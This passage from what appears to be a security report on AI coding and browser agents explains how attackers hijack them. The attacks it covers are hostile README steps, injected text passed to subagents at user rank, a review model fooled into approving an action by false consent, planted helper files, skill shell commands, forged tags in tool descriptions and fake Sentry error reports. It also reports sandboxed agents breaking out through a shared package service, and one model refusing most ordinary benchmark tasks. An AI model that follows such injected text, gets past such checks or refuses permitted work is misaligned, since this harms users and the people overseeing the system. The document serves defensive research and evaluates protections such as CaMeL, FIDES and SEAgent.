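Pinning dependencies to fixed versions has the best record. LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because it pinned every dependency. The October figures also suggest how much pinning helps. At 23 million downloads a week, the package would have had about 237,000 downloads while the bad version was on PyPI, but the bad version had only about 49,000. This comparison is rough because download rates vary during the day, but most downloads probably went to older versions that people had pinned.

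The pin also has to cover indirect dependencies. A lockfile does this by listing the exact version of everything a project installs. Container labels can mislead. In October, "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the harmful image, so anyone who relied on the "stable" label got the malware. Pinning an image by its hash avoids this.

Waiting a day would have been enough in every case except postmark-mcp, where even a week would have been slightly too short. Willison (2026) notes that version 26.1 of pip supports both lockfiles and a waiting period. Malware could still be found if everybody waited, because detection doesn't have to depend on early victims. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the October release within six minutes. A more serious concern is that these cases include only attacks that somebody caught, and malware that goes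 unnoticed for a month would get through a waiting period of a week.

Pinning and waiting also delay fixes, and a pipeline pinned to an old version of Unstructured would still be vulnerable to a hostile attachment. Users can make an exception for security fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as one, so the exception should depend on an independent advisory, not on the package's own release notes. LiteLLM plans to give the most serious fixes to users of a private registry first, because AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack. Everyone else would stay exposed until the public release.

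Blocking installation scripts would have stopped only two of the five attacks. It would have defeated the Cline release completely, since the script was the only change, and the Nx malware as the researchers describe it. The code in the other three attacks ran later, on import, when Python started or when the agent sent an email. Attackers who expect installation scripts to be blocked can move their code so that it runs later too.

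Provenance records work best against attackers who publish with a stolen token. The Nx, Cline and March LiteLLM attackers published outside the projects' normal release processes, so their packages would have lacked a valid record from those processes. Provenance records protect users only if the project always provides one and the installer rejects packages without a valid one.

The postmark-mcp developer published his own package, so a valid record would have shown only that the harmful line was his. In October, the attacker controlled LiteLLM's release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that he switched off a protection on the code and made the process build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The resulting packages were properly signed, so a check for a valid signature alone would have passed. The build record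 for the container image contained the false name, so a check that compared it with the expected one would have failed.

None of these controls should depend on the model's cooperation. An agent with shell access may respond to a failed installation by trying a newer version or turning off the setting that blocked it. A company can run its own registry containing only approved package versions and block access to public registries from the machines where agents work.

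## Repository files, documentation and tool descriptions taken as instructions

A company's own registry controls which packages an agent can install, but not what the agent does with the instructions that come with them. Most packages include a README, a text file that explains how to install and use the software.

When the office manager asks her agent to install the price-list converter, the agent follows the steps written by the package's author. These might include copying a settings file, creating a folder and running a setup script. If the author adds a step that uploads a "backup" of her customer list, it looks like all the others. A rule against following any instruction in a file would block both the upload and the installation. The agent therefore has to judge which steps the installation needs, which is hard because honest installations often do odd things, such as downloading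 a script and running it immediately.

### Private files leaked by following a README

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent follows a hostile step of this kind. They collected README files from 500 GitHub projects in five programming languages and added instructions to send a private file to an outsider. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on random samples of 200 files, repeating each experiment three times. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server. The success rate was as high as 85%.

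Direct commands worked best, probably because a README consists mostly of commands and another one attracts little attention. The agent often treated a step phrased as a suggestion as optional and skipped it. Appeals to a team or to company policy worked better than suggestions but not as well as commands.

The researchers also moved the hostile step from the README to a linked file, or behind a chain of up to five links. The table shows three of the seven actions they tested, with the reported proportions converted to successes out of seven trials.

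| Action | No link | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file with an online application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the file to a server with a shell command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Email the file to someone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent was much more careful about emailing a file than about uploading it, although both send the file off the computer. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow only one level of links. That limit would do little against this attack, because an attacker could put the hostile step one link away, where it worked at least as well as in the original document.

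Fifteen people each reviewed three READMEs, and none of them identified the hostile instruction either. But their task was to improve the text's clarity, not to look for attacks, so the result is weak evidence of what a security review would catch.

Some language models detected hostile steps better than the paper's conclusion suggests. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a hostile step and none of the harmless ones. When the step was in a linked file, GPT-4o flagged only 30% and o3 only 10%. A harness that uses such a detector therefore has to run it on every file the agent opens.

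Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so the 85% doesn't describe current agents. In a simulation with four other older models, between 46% and 79% of attempts led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. Another agent, OpenDevin, wrote the right command to copy the private file out, but its container blocked outgoing traffic. Kao and colleagues call this a gap in capability, not in security, but stopping such commands is one of the main reasons to put an agent in a container.

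### How a harness ranks text

To limit such attacks, model developers train models to weigh each piece of text by the label the harness gives it. The developer's standing instructions, usually called the system message, rank highest, followed by the user's requests and then the results of tool calls, including file contents.

Current models resist plain README attacks much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on a small project whose README told them to run a malicious script. It tried 13 objectives, such as stealing a service's key, deleting a database and opening the computer to remote commands, with up to ten attempts at each. Under the most effective of three established methods, Gemini CLI carried out seven of the 13, Qwen Code and OpenCode one each, and Claude Code, Codex and Kimi none. The script's code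 made its purpose plain, so this attack was probably easier to recognise than a request to back up a file.

He et al. then looked for ways to make the harness change the label. In slightly simplified notation, let P(c) be the rank at which a piece of text c first reaches a model, and H(c) the rank the harness gives c when building a later input. The ranks are ordered tool < user < system. Whenever H(c) > P(c), the text has gained authority that its writer never had. They call this instruction privilege escalation.

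Many harnesses let an agent delegate part of its task to a subagent, which is a fresh run of a model with its own input. The main agent writes a message describing the work, and the harness passes it to the subagent as a user message. Anything the main agent copied from a README into that message then has the same authority as a request from the user.

In one test, a project file contained an instruction for Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. Codex read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. When the file instead contained an instruction to give the job to a subagent, the subagent, running the same model, started the server.

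### A reviewer that trusts the label

Some harnesses use a second model to review risky actions before they run. This model receives the proposed action and a record of the conversation, and judges whether the user wanted the action. The review stopped every plain README attack on the three harnesses that offered it.

The reviewer didn't stop the attack through a subagent. The hostile file had Codex pass on a message saying that the sender knew the risks. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing.

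The attacks achieved all 13 objectives on every harness tested, with and without automatic review. The researchers stopped after the first success at each objective, so the success rate per attempt is more informative. The last two columns cover only the second stage of a related attack, described below. A dash means the harness has no automatic review.

| Harness and model | Subagent, no review | Subagent, with review | Planted helper, no review | Planted helper, with review |
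|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 31.7% | 37.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 61.7% | 59.1% | 65.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.7% | – | 86.7% | – |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 64.9% | – | 86.7% | – |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.5% | – | 86.7% | – |

Each rate is based on 13 to 41 attempts, so small differences mean little. For example, Claude Code's higher rate with review is probably due to chance.

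A custom subagent is a named helper with its own standing instructions, which the harness loads from a file at system rank. The planted-helper attack first used the subagent method to run a script that installed a hostile helper under the name of a built-in one. When the user later asked the agent to start an ordinary program, the agent gave the job to this helper, which added a call to malicious code. The rates in the table assume the helper is already installed. On Claude Code with review, installation succeeded 46.2% of the time, so the chance that both stages succeed is about 0.462 × 0.765, or 35%.

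An attacker who can run the installation script has already run code on the victim's machine. The helper adds persistence, because its instructions return in later sessions.

The helper worked best when its instructions gave only the location of the malicious code. When they contained the code itself, Claude Code refused all 13 objectives and Codex with review carried out only one, but OpenCode still carried out all 13. Models are more likely to follow instructions that have a high rank, but they don't always follow plainly harmful ones.

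Stored goals and scheduled tasks can raise the rank of text in the same way. An agent can save a goal, which the harness repeats as a user message until the work is finished, or schedule a prompt that arrives as a user message hours later. He et al. tested one or both features in each of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 attack objectives every time. Scheduling also makes the attack hard to trace, since the file that supplied the prompt may be gone when the task runs.

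The paper reports no response from the vendors.

### Why correct ranking isn't enough

A subagent that follows a user message is doing what its developers trained it to do. It cannot detect that the message came from a README, because the harness discarded that information.

The attack succeeds if the main agent passes the hostile step to a subagent and the subagent carries it out. In Claude Code without review, the main agent passed the step on about 32% of the time, and the subagent then carried it out 100% of the time. Training the model to distrust files can make the main agent less likely to pass the step on, because it still sees the README as a file. This training doesn't affect whether the subagent carries out the step, because to the subagent the order seems to come from the user.

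The attack by He and colleagues still requires the main agent to follow a stranger's advice to delegate, so their claim that it doesn't rely on prompt injection isn't quite right. But that advice is much easier to accept than an instruction to run a backdoor. For Claude Code, they only needed a file that recommended delegating any task with clear steps, which is sensible advice in a legitimate project.

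The harness could label a delegated message as coming from another agent, and show the reviewer only what the user typed as evidence of approval. This would stop the reviewer from mistaking words from the README for the user's consent, though it wouldn't identify which words came from the README.

### Files that load without a request

Programmers often use a rule file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to give coding agents standing advice, such as how to name things or which tests to run. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The harness shows the model each skill's name and description, and loads the rest when the model selects that skill. Harnesses find many of these files automatically, so a stranger's text can enter the model's input without the model opening the file.

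Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined where 12 harnesses get the text they send to a model in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* They used an AI system to find possible sources in each harness's code, then planted random strings in those sources and checked which strings reached the model and under what label. They confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (65%) entered at system rank and 30 (11%) at tool rank.

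Agent harnesses give similar files different levels of authority. A project's rule file is treated as a user message in Codex and Claude Code, but gets system-level authority in Cline, Kimi, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code. The same sentence written by a stranger can therefore have more authority in one harness than in another.

Some sources of instructions are easy to overlook. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline include a list of the project's file names in the prompt, so an attacker can write an instruction as a file name. Claude Code includes, at system rank, the five most recent commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to their changes), so a contributor could submit harmless code with a hostile message.

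Li and colleagues then tested 1,761 paths by which text could move from one source to another that ranks higher or lasts longer. A web page might cause the agent to save a sentence in a rule file, which the harness would load in later sessions. With GPT-5.5, the planted text arrived through 1,315 of these paths (75%), and the model followed it in 1,034 (59% of the total). Claude Code with Opus 4.6 followed it in 31 of 51 (61%).

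The planted instructions were harmless, such as running a "hello world" script, and a model would probably refuse dangerous ones more often. But the researchers generated them automatically from a simple template, and a person might write more persuasive ones. The paper doesn't break these rates down by permission setting, but it reports that ten of the 12 agents could change their own configuration when running without approvals, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user.

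### A website template

The paper's main demonstration starts with an artist called Alice, who asks Claude Code to build her a personal website like one she has seen. The agent finds that the site's owner offers the source files for download. Alice approves the download, and the agent unpacks the archive in a temporary folder outside her project.

When the agent reads a page from the archive, the harness searches nearby folders and finds a skill the attacker put there. The harness adds the skill's name and description to the model's input without approval from the model or Alice. According to its description, the skill customises this template, which is the agent's task, so the model uses it.

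Claude Code lets a skill include shell commands, which the harness runs to fill in details before it loads the skill's text. The attack began with text on a website and used such a command to download a program and run it on Alice's computer, without the model ever receiving a request to run anything malicious. According to Li and colleagues, no warning appeared because the attack used only commands that Alice had already approved during the session.

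The harness always loads the skill, and it always runs the command if the model uses the skill. But the model might not use it, and the paper gives no success rate for the whole attack.

### A correct warning that becomes a command

In a demonstration, a programmer asked Cline to read a GitHub issue, warned it about prompt injection, and told it to print any hostile instructions instead of following them. The model identified the attack and printed the text as asked, but the attack still worked.

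Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's reply. The hostile text contained those tags, so when the model quoted it, the harness ran the quotation as a command. The command created a rule file with an instruction for the agent to approve the attacker's future code, and changed Cline's settings so that later commands would run without approval. The model had already detected this injection, so training it to detect injections would not have helped.

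Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk. The researchers want vendors to publish a list of every source their harness loads, with its rank, so that users could at least find out that a commit message reaches the model as part of its standing instructions.

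### Tool descriptions

The model normally receives the descriptions of a server's tools before the agent has called any of them, so a hostile description can affect tasks that don't use the tool. For example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction to read a private file before sending any email and include the file's contents in the message. An agent that followed this instruction would leak the file through its ordinary mail tool, even if the converter worked perfectly. Unlike an attack through malicious package code, this one doesn't require hostile code to run on the user's machine.

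Skill descriptions work in much the same way, and Li and colleagues found that seven of the 12 harnesses load them at system rank. Harnesses usually use tags to mark where a description begins and ends. The tags are ordinary text, so an attacker can write a false closing tag inside the description, and the model may treat the next sentence as the harness's own instruction.

A hostile tool description can present the harmful action as a security check that has to come first. The most effective of the plain README attacks by He and colleagues used this approach, which they borrowed from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools on real MCP servers. Its modest results in READMEs don't show how well it works in tool descriptions, which may rank above READMEs.

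Reading a tool's description before connecting its server helps only if the description stays the same. The server can send a new one later, and many users will never look again.

### A fake error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A site includes a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. The key can't be used to read anything, but anyone who copies it can submit a false report.

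Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that the company calls Agentjacking. The attacker submits an error to Sentry whose text includes a section called "Resolution", formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the site's open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's tool server, reads that the solution is to run a certain npm package, and runs it with the developer's permissions. The package can collect cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

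The attack can work even when the harness correctly labels the report as a result from Sentry's tool and gives it no higher rank. The label identifies the service that delivered the text, not the person who wrote it. Sentry's tool server returns its own advice together with a stranger's words, so the agent can't tell them apart by their source.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and saw more than 100 agents act on its planted errors. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, these agents ran a test package that Tenet controlled. TechSpective (2026) reports that one belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the agents belonged to real organisations. But not necessarily all 2,388 organisations are at risk, because Sentry intends these keys to be public and the attack works only if an organisation also lets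 an agent read the reports and run commands.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* cites Tenet as saying that Sentry acknowledged the report of 3 June and began filtering out one specific string. An attacker could get around this filter by rewording the text.

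The tested version of the attack relied on a package from the public npm registry. A company that allows its agents to install only approved packages would have blocked it, however the model interpreted the error report. Tenet Security therefore overstates its case by calling the attack invisible to every security control.

### Does opening a project mean trusting it?

Makers of coding agents could respond to many of these findings by saying that a user who opens a project has chosen to trust it. On this view, a project's rule file is like its build script, and someone who doesn't trust the author shouldn't run either. Some tools ask users to confirm that they trust a folder when they first open it.

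The argument is strongest for He and colleagues' tests, in which the attacker's project contained a malicious setup script, because a developer who followed the README by hand would have run the same script. But most of the agents refused to run it until the harness changed the label, and users may reasonably rely on those refusals.

In other cases, the hostile text didn't come from anything the user had agreed to trust:

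| Case | What the user had chosen to trust | Where the hostile text came from |
|---|---|---|
| Website template | Her own website project | An archive in a temporary folder |
| Code review with Codex | Her own project and its rule file | A stranger's proposed change |
| Gemini CLI in a sandbox | Nothing outside the sandbox | A rule file deep inside an unfamiliar project |
| Agentjacking | Her own code and the Sentry service | Anyone with the site's public key |

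Li and colleagues set up Codex to review proposed code changes and merge the good ones. A contributor added a file named AGENTS.override.md, which Codex loads in place of the project's normal rule file. The file contained an instruction to ignore the folder with a serious security hole, and Codex approved the change. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Codex found the hole. Trusting a project can't mean trusting everyone who proposes a change to it, because reviewers still have to decide whether to accept the change.

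The Gemini user didn't trust the project, so he read the obvious rule files and ran the agent in a sandbox. But he missed a rule file that had the agent save an instruction to its global memory, and the memory tool could write outside the sandbox. The instruction then applied in his other projects too. Even if he had trusted this project, he would not have agreed to let its author instruct the agent in all the others.

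Vendors could make the argument more convincing by limiting what a harness loads. The harness could take rule files and skills only from the folder the user opened, use the maintainers' accepted version when reviewing a change, and ask the user again if one of these files is new or different. These limits would have stopped the template and code-review attacks, but not Agentjacking, which uses none of these files.

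A single question about trust also covers too much. The office manager may be happy to let the converter's author turn her price list into a spreadsheet, but if she confirms that she trusts the folder, the author can also use the rule file to advise an agent that reads her mail.

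## Which defences stop which attacks

A harness can limit what each component can do, which reduces the harm if the office manager trusts the wrong author. The oldest way to do this is to run a risky component somewhere with nothing worth stealing.

### A parser with nothing to steal

The harness can start a fresh container or virtual machine for each file, holding only the parser and that file. The environment has no credentials, no network access and one small folder for temporary files. The harness deletes the environment once the parser has returned its text.

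Opening each file in its own isolated environment, then deleting that environment, would have contained most of the file attacks described earlier. The attachment that escaped its folder in Unstructured could have overwritten only files that were about to be deleted, and the hostile form in Tika could have read little besides the document that contained it. Deleting the environment also protects the next file. If one long-running process handled every invoice, an attacker's code could stay there and alter invoices from other suppliers.

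Some parsers are harder to isolate. For example, vLLM decoded videos inside the model server, which needs network access and handles every user's prompts. To isolate the decoder, the operator would have to run it in another process and pass only the raw frames to the server. Containers share the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

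Network restrictions have to cover indirect connections too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes two cases where they didn't. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for ping, which looks up a server's name over the network. A hostile instruction in a code file could make the agent leak a key through that lookup. In the other case, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, but shared a service for fetching packages. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then compromised Hugging Face's systems.

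Isolating the parser doesn't reduce I(parser), because the agent still acts on the text the parser returns. But a disposable parser handles only one file, so an attacker who takes it over gains very little beyond what an ordinary injection would give them, unless the harness trusts some of the output, such as the sender's name, more than the rest.

The price-list converter could run the same way, with the price list as its only input. Tool servers usually can't, because they need a credential and a connection to work. The postmark-mcp server sent its stolen copies through Postmark, so a rule that let it contact only Postmark would not have stopped the theft.

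### Credentials for one task

A separate program, called a broker, can hold the manager's mail token. The harness requests the attachment to a message, and the broker fetches it. An attacker who takes over the harness can't copy the token, but can send requests to the broker while in control. The broker should therefore also limit what the harness may request during each task. To summarise an invoice, for example, the harness needs to read one message but doesn't need to send any.

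Such a limit also works against hostile text. If the broker blocks outgoing mail during this errand, the agent can't forward last month's correspondence, whatever the model outputs. The protection is weaker when the errand needs the dangerous permission. If the agent has to reply to the supplier, a hostile invoice could lead it to include something confidential. For a payment, the broker could enforce a maximum of $4,800 and allow only a known account. This would stop both inflated invoices described earlier, as long as the maximum came from the manager and not from the invoice.

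Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the model behind Chrome's agent has no direct access to stored passwords and that the user must confirm before the agent signs in with Google's password manager. Once it has signed in, though, the agent can act on the site without knowing the password.

A credential's permissions matter as much as where it is kept, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. Resources the agent shares with programs that hold stronger credentials also matter, as the build cache did in the Cline case.

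### How CaMeL plans before it reads

The limits so far leave the model reading hostile text and choosing the next action. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For a request to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the steps would be:

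1. A privileged model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the total and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a value from the invoice, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything the program computes from that value carries the tags too.
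4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

An instruction in the invoice to forward the manager's mail can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the invoice. The invoice can still affect which of the program's branches run and which values the tools receive.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked CaMeL with false values. A homeowner asked an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added his own ID to that message. CaMeL followed the correct plan and gave the attacker access. A policy that rejected every ID from a message would also block the homeowner's legitimate request. To catch the attacker's ID, a policy would need a separate record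 of the daughter's ID to compare it with.

CaMeL also works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, the privileged model, which writes the plan, can't follow a README's installation instructions without seeing them, but showing them to it would let the README's author influence the plan.

### What CaMeL stops, and what it costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated workplace, Slack, banking and travel tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the security claim more strongly than the performance claim.

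Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each. Without the CaMeL defence, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded on average. When every agent ran CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded.

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a main agent had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack. It included the summary, which contained a hostile instruction from the database, in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Coding agents have the same weakness when a harness passes text from a README to a subagent as a user message.

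The repaired design, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the privileged model reads, and values from tools, which stay hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded against this design.

In a test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone must first document each tool's output format.

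These tests used CaMeL without policies in step 4, so they measured only the separation of planning from data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning the policies on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Their own system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, which suggests that strict checks need not reduce task completion so much. But they tested it only on the banking tasks.

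Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tags can miss leaks of secrets. If a program changes a value only when a secret condition holds, leaving the value unchanged also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't tag the value in that case. They used proof-checking software to prove that their own system tracks such flows correctly.

### Following labels with FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes but restricts its actions according to what it has read. This approach is called information-flow control. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for integrity, meaning whether it comes from a trusted source, and another for confidentiality (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

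In simplified form, the rule is that when the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read the result. Suppose the manager and the supplier may read the invoice, while the manager and her accountant may read the budget. Only the manager may read a summary of both, so the harness would block the agent from emailing it to the supplier or the accountant.

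The model's whole input gets a label in the same way. Once the agent reads the invoice, its input is untrusted, and a policy can forbid it from sending mail or making payments. Such a policy would make the agent useless for many tasks, so FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The model sees a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the model needs a fact about the contents, such as whether an invoice is overdue, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format such as yes or no, which gives an attacker much less room to influence the agent than a paragraph would.

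With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the policies turned off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, and practical attacks succeeded against both. The variables therefore helped the agent complete tasks under strict policies, but they weren't enough to protect it on their own.

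Later tests show that results depend heavily on the configuration. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against an optimised attack through hostile tools, using the model GLM-4.6. Three kinds of attack succeeded 20.6%, 22.9% and 11.1% of the time. The paper distinguishes its version from the original FIDES, so these results don't refute Microsoft's.

*APPA* (2026) compares FIDES with its own system, also called APPA, which helps an agent recover after a policy blocks it. With enforcement off, agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. In the paper's harder setting, agents completed 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks without a successful attack under one version of FIDES, depending on the model, and 69.2% to 76.7% under APPA. APPA's developers ran the comparison and chose which FIDES configurations to include.

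Much of the method's downside comes from labels that spread too far. A model combines everything in its input, so it is safest to assume that each output depends on all of it. After a long task, nearly everything is labelled both untrusted and confidential. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the other labels. On one small model, it removed half of the unnecessary spread but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. That might be a good trade-off for office work, but labels based on estimates don't provide the certainty that made the method attractive.

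### A guardrail for browser agents

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler form of separation in BrowserOS and Nanobrowser. Both agents have a planner, which decides the next part of the task, and a navigator, which chooses individual actions such as clicks. In BrowserOS, the planner normally receives the web page's text. Lee and colleagues removed that text from the planner's input and added a second model, the guardrail, to check each of the navigator's actions against the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions.

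They ran 100 web tasks with and without the defence, and planted an injection for each task.

| Product | Injection success before | Injection success after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% | 0% | 27% | 29% |

In BrowserOS, keeping page text from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attempts. In the other 15, the navigator still tried to carry out the injection and the guardrail blocked it. Some of the 85 would probably have failed anyway, since 11 attempts failed when no defence was in place. Nanobrowser's planner never received the page's text, so all of Nanobrowser's improvement came from the guardrail.

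Each injection asked only that the agent open a web address. The researchers had altered the injections to get around the products' existing protections, but not the new defence. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 100 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. An adaptive attacker could also try to influence the guardrail through the navigator, because the guardrail considers the navigator's reason for each action and the navigator has read the hostile page. Zenity's attacks on Comet succeeded by making each harmful step look necessary for the user's task.

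The drop in BrowserOS's completed tasks, from 20 to 14, may be partly due to chance. But some loss is likely, because a planner without access to the page has less information.

If a compromised renderer forged the user's request, the guardrail wouldn't stop the attack, because it would compare the agent's actions with the forged request. The harness also needs to check where each request came from.

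### Limits on which sites the agent may reach

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit the damage when an injection succeeds. For each task, a gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. Parker describes one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The browser doesn't show the model any frame from a site outside both sets.

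If the manager asks for a price comparison, her bank and mailbox should be in neither set. A hostile shop could then mislead the agent about prices but couldn't use it to read her mail. This would hold even if the attacker had taken over the shop's renderer process and rewritten the page. Chrome also checks web addresses that the model generates and allows only known public ones. This should stop an agent from leaking a secret by putting it in an address, as in the HotCRP demonstration.

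The limit gives much less protection when the task itself involves both the attacker's text and the private data. For example, an agent that summarises email has to read the mailbox, which contains private messages and may also contain a stranger's message with instructions for the agent.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands hostile input. Keeping web pages away from the gating function helps, but the planner proposes new sites after reading those pages. A page could claim that the task requires another site, and the planner might repeat the claim to the gating function in more neutral words.

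Chrome's first version was also simpler than the full design, tracking only the sites where the agent could act, not those it could read. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing a few weeks later, found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other sites.

Chrome uses another model, the User Alignment Critic, to review each action. The critic receives only information about the action, such as its type, and no unfiltered page content. It therefore has less information for spotting subtle attacks than Lee and colleagues' guardrail, but a page also has less chance to influence it. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, and tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies showing that people often miss warnings or stop reading them, so frequent confirmations are a poor main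 defence.

### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, rules that a program can't change decide what it may do. Ji and colleagues applied this to agents in January 2026 with a system called SEAgent. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trusted or private. It also labels the databases and other agents involved.

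During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has travelled and checks it for forbidden paths before a tool runs. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted external source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The rule still applies if an agent delegates the work and the path passes through several agents. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule.

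SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. It also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, including attacks through poisoned databases. But it assumes that the tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a malicious package or tool server.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks. On one, average accuracy was 68.29% with SEAgent's memory system turned on and 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. In another test, for multi-agent systems, they didn't enforce any policies. None of these results shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent could finish while blocking the benchmark's attacks.

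That gap matters because the rule just described would probably block the manager's task. Her agent must read an outsider's invoice and then make a payment, which is a path from untrusted data to a sensitive action. She could permit that path, but the exception would also cover dishonest invoices.

The only two false alarms show the same problem. Both occurred on tasks with at least three tools, when the agent consulted Wikipedia before doing something sensitive. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let attackers put text in a trusted source.

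Someone has to write these rules, and an agent's tasks vary far more than an ordinary program's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a user's request into a correct rule as an unsolved research problem. A language model can draft the rule but may get it wrong. Even a correct rule protects the user only if the component that checks a request and the component that acts on it read the same request. Zenity twice got around Perplexity's block on file addresses, which was also a fixed rule.

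### How much better models help

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, using the same 949 cases for each. Their figures are some of the most recent for models on their own.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
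| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

A low attack success rate can have several causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed few tasks of any kind, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in one run, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. GPT-5.5's low rate is more impressive because it also completed the most tasks.

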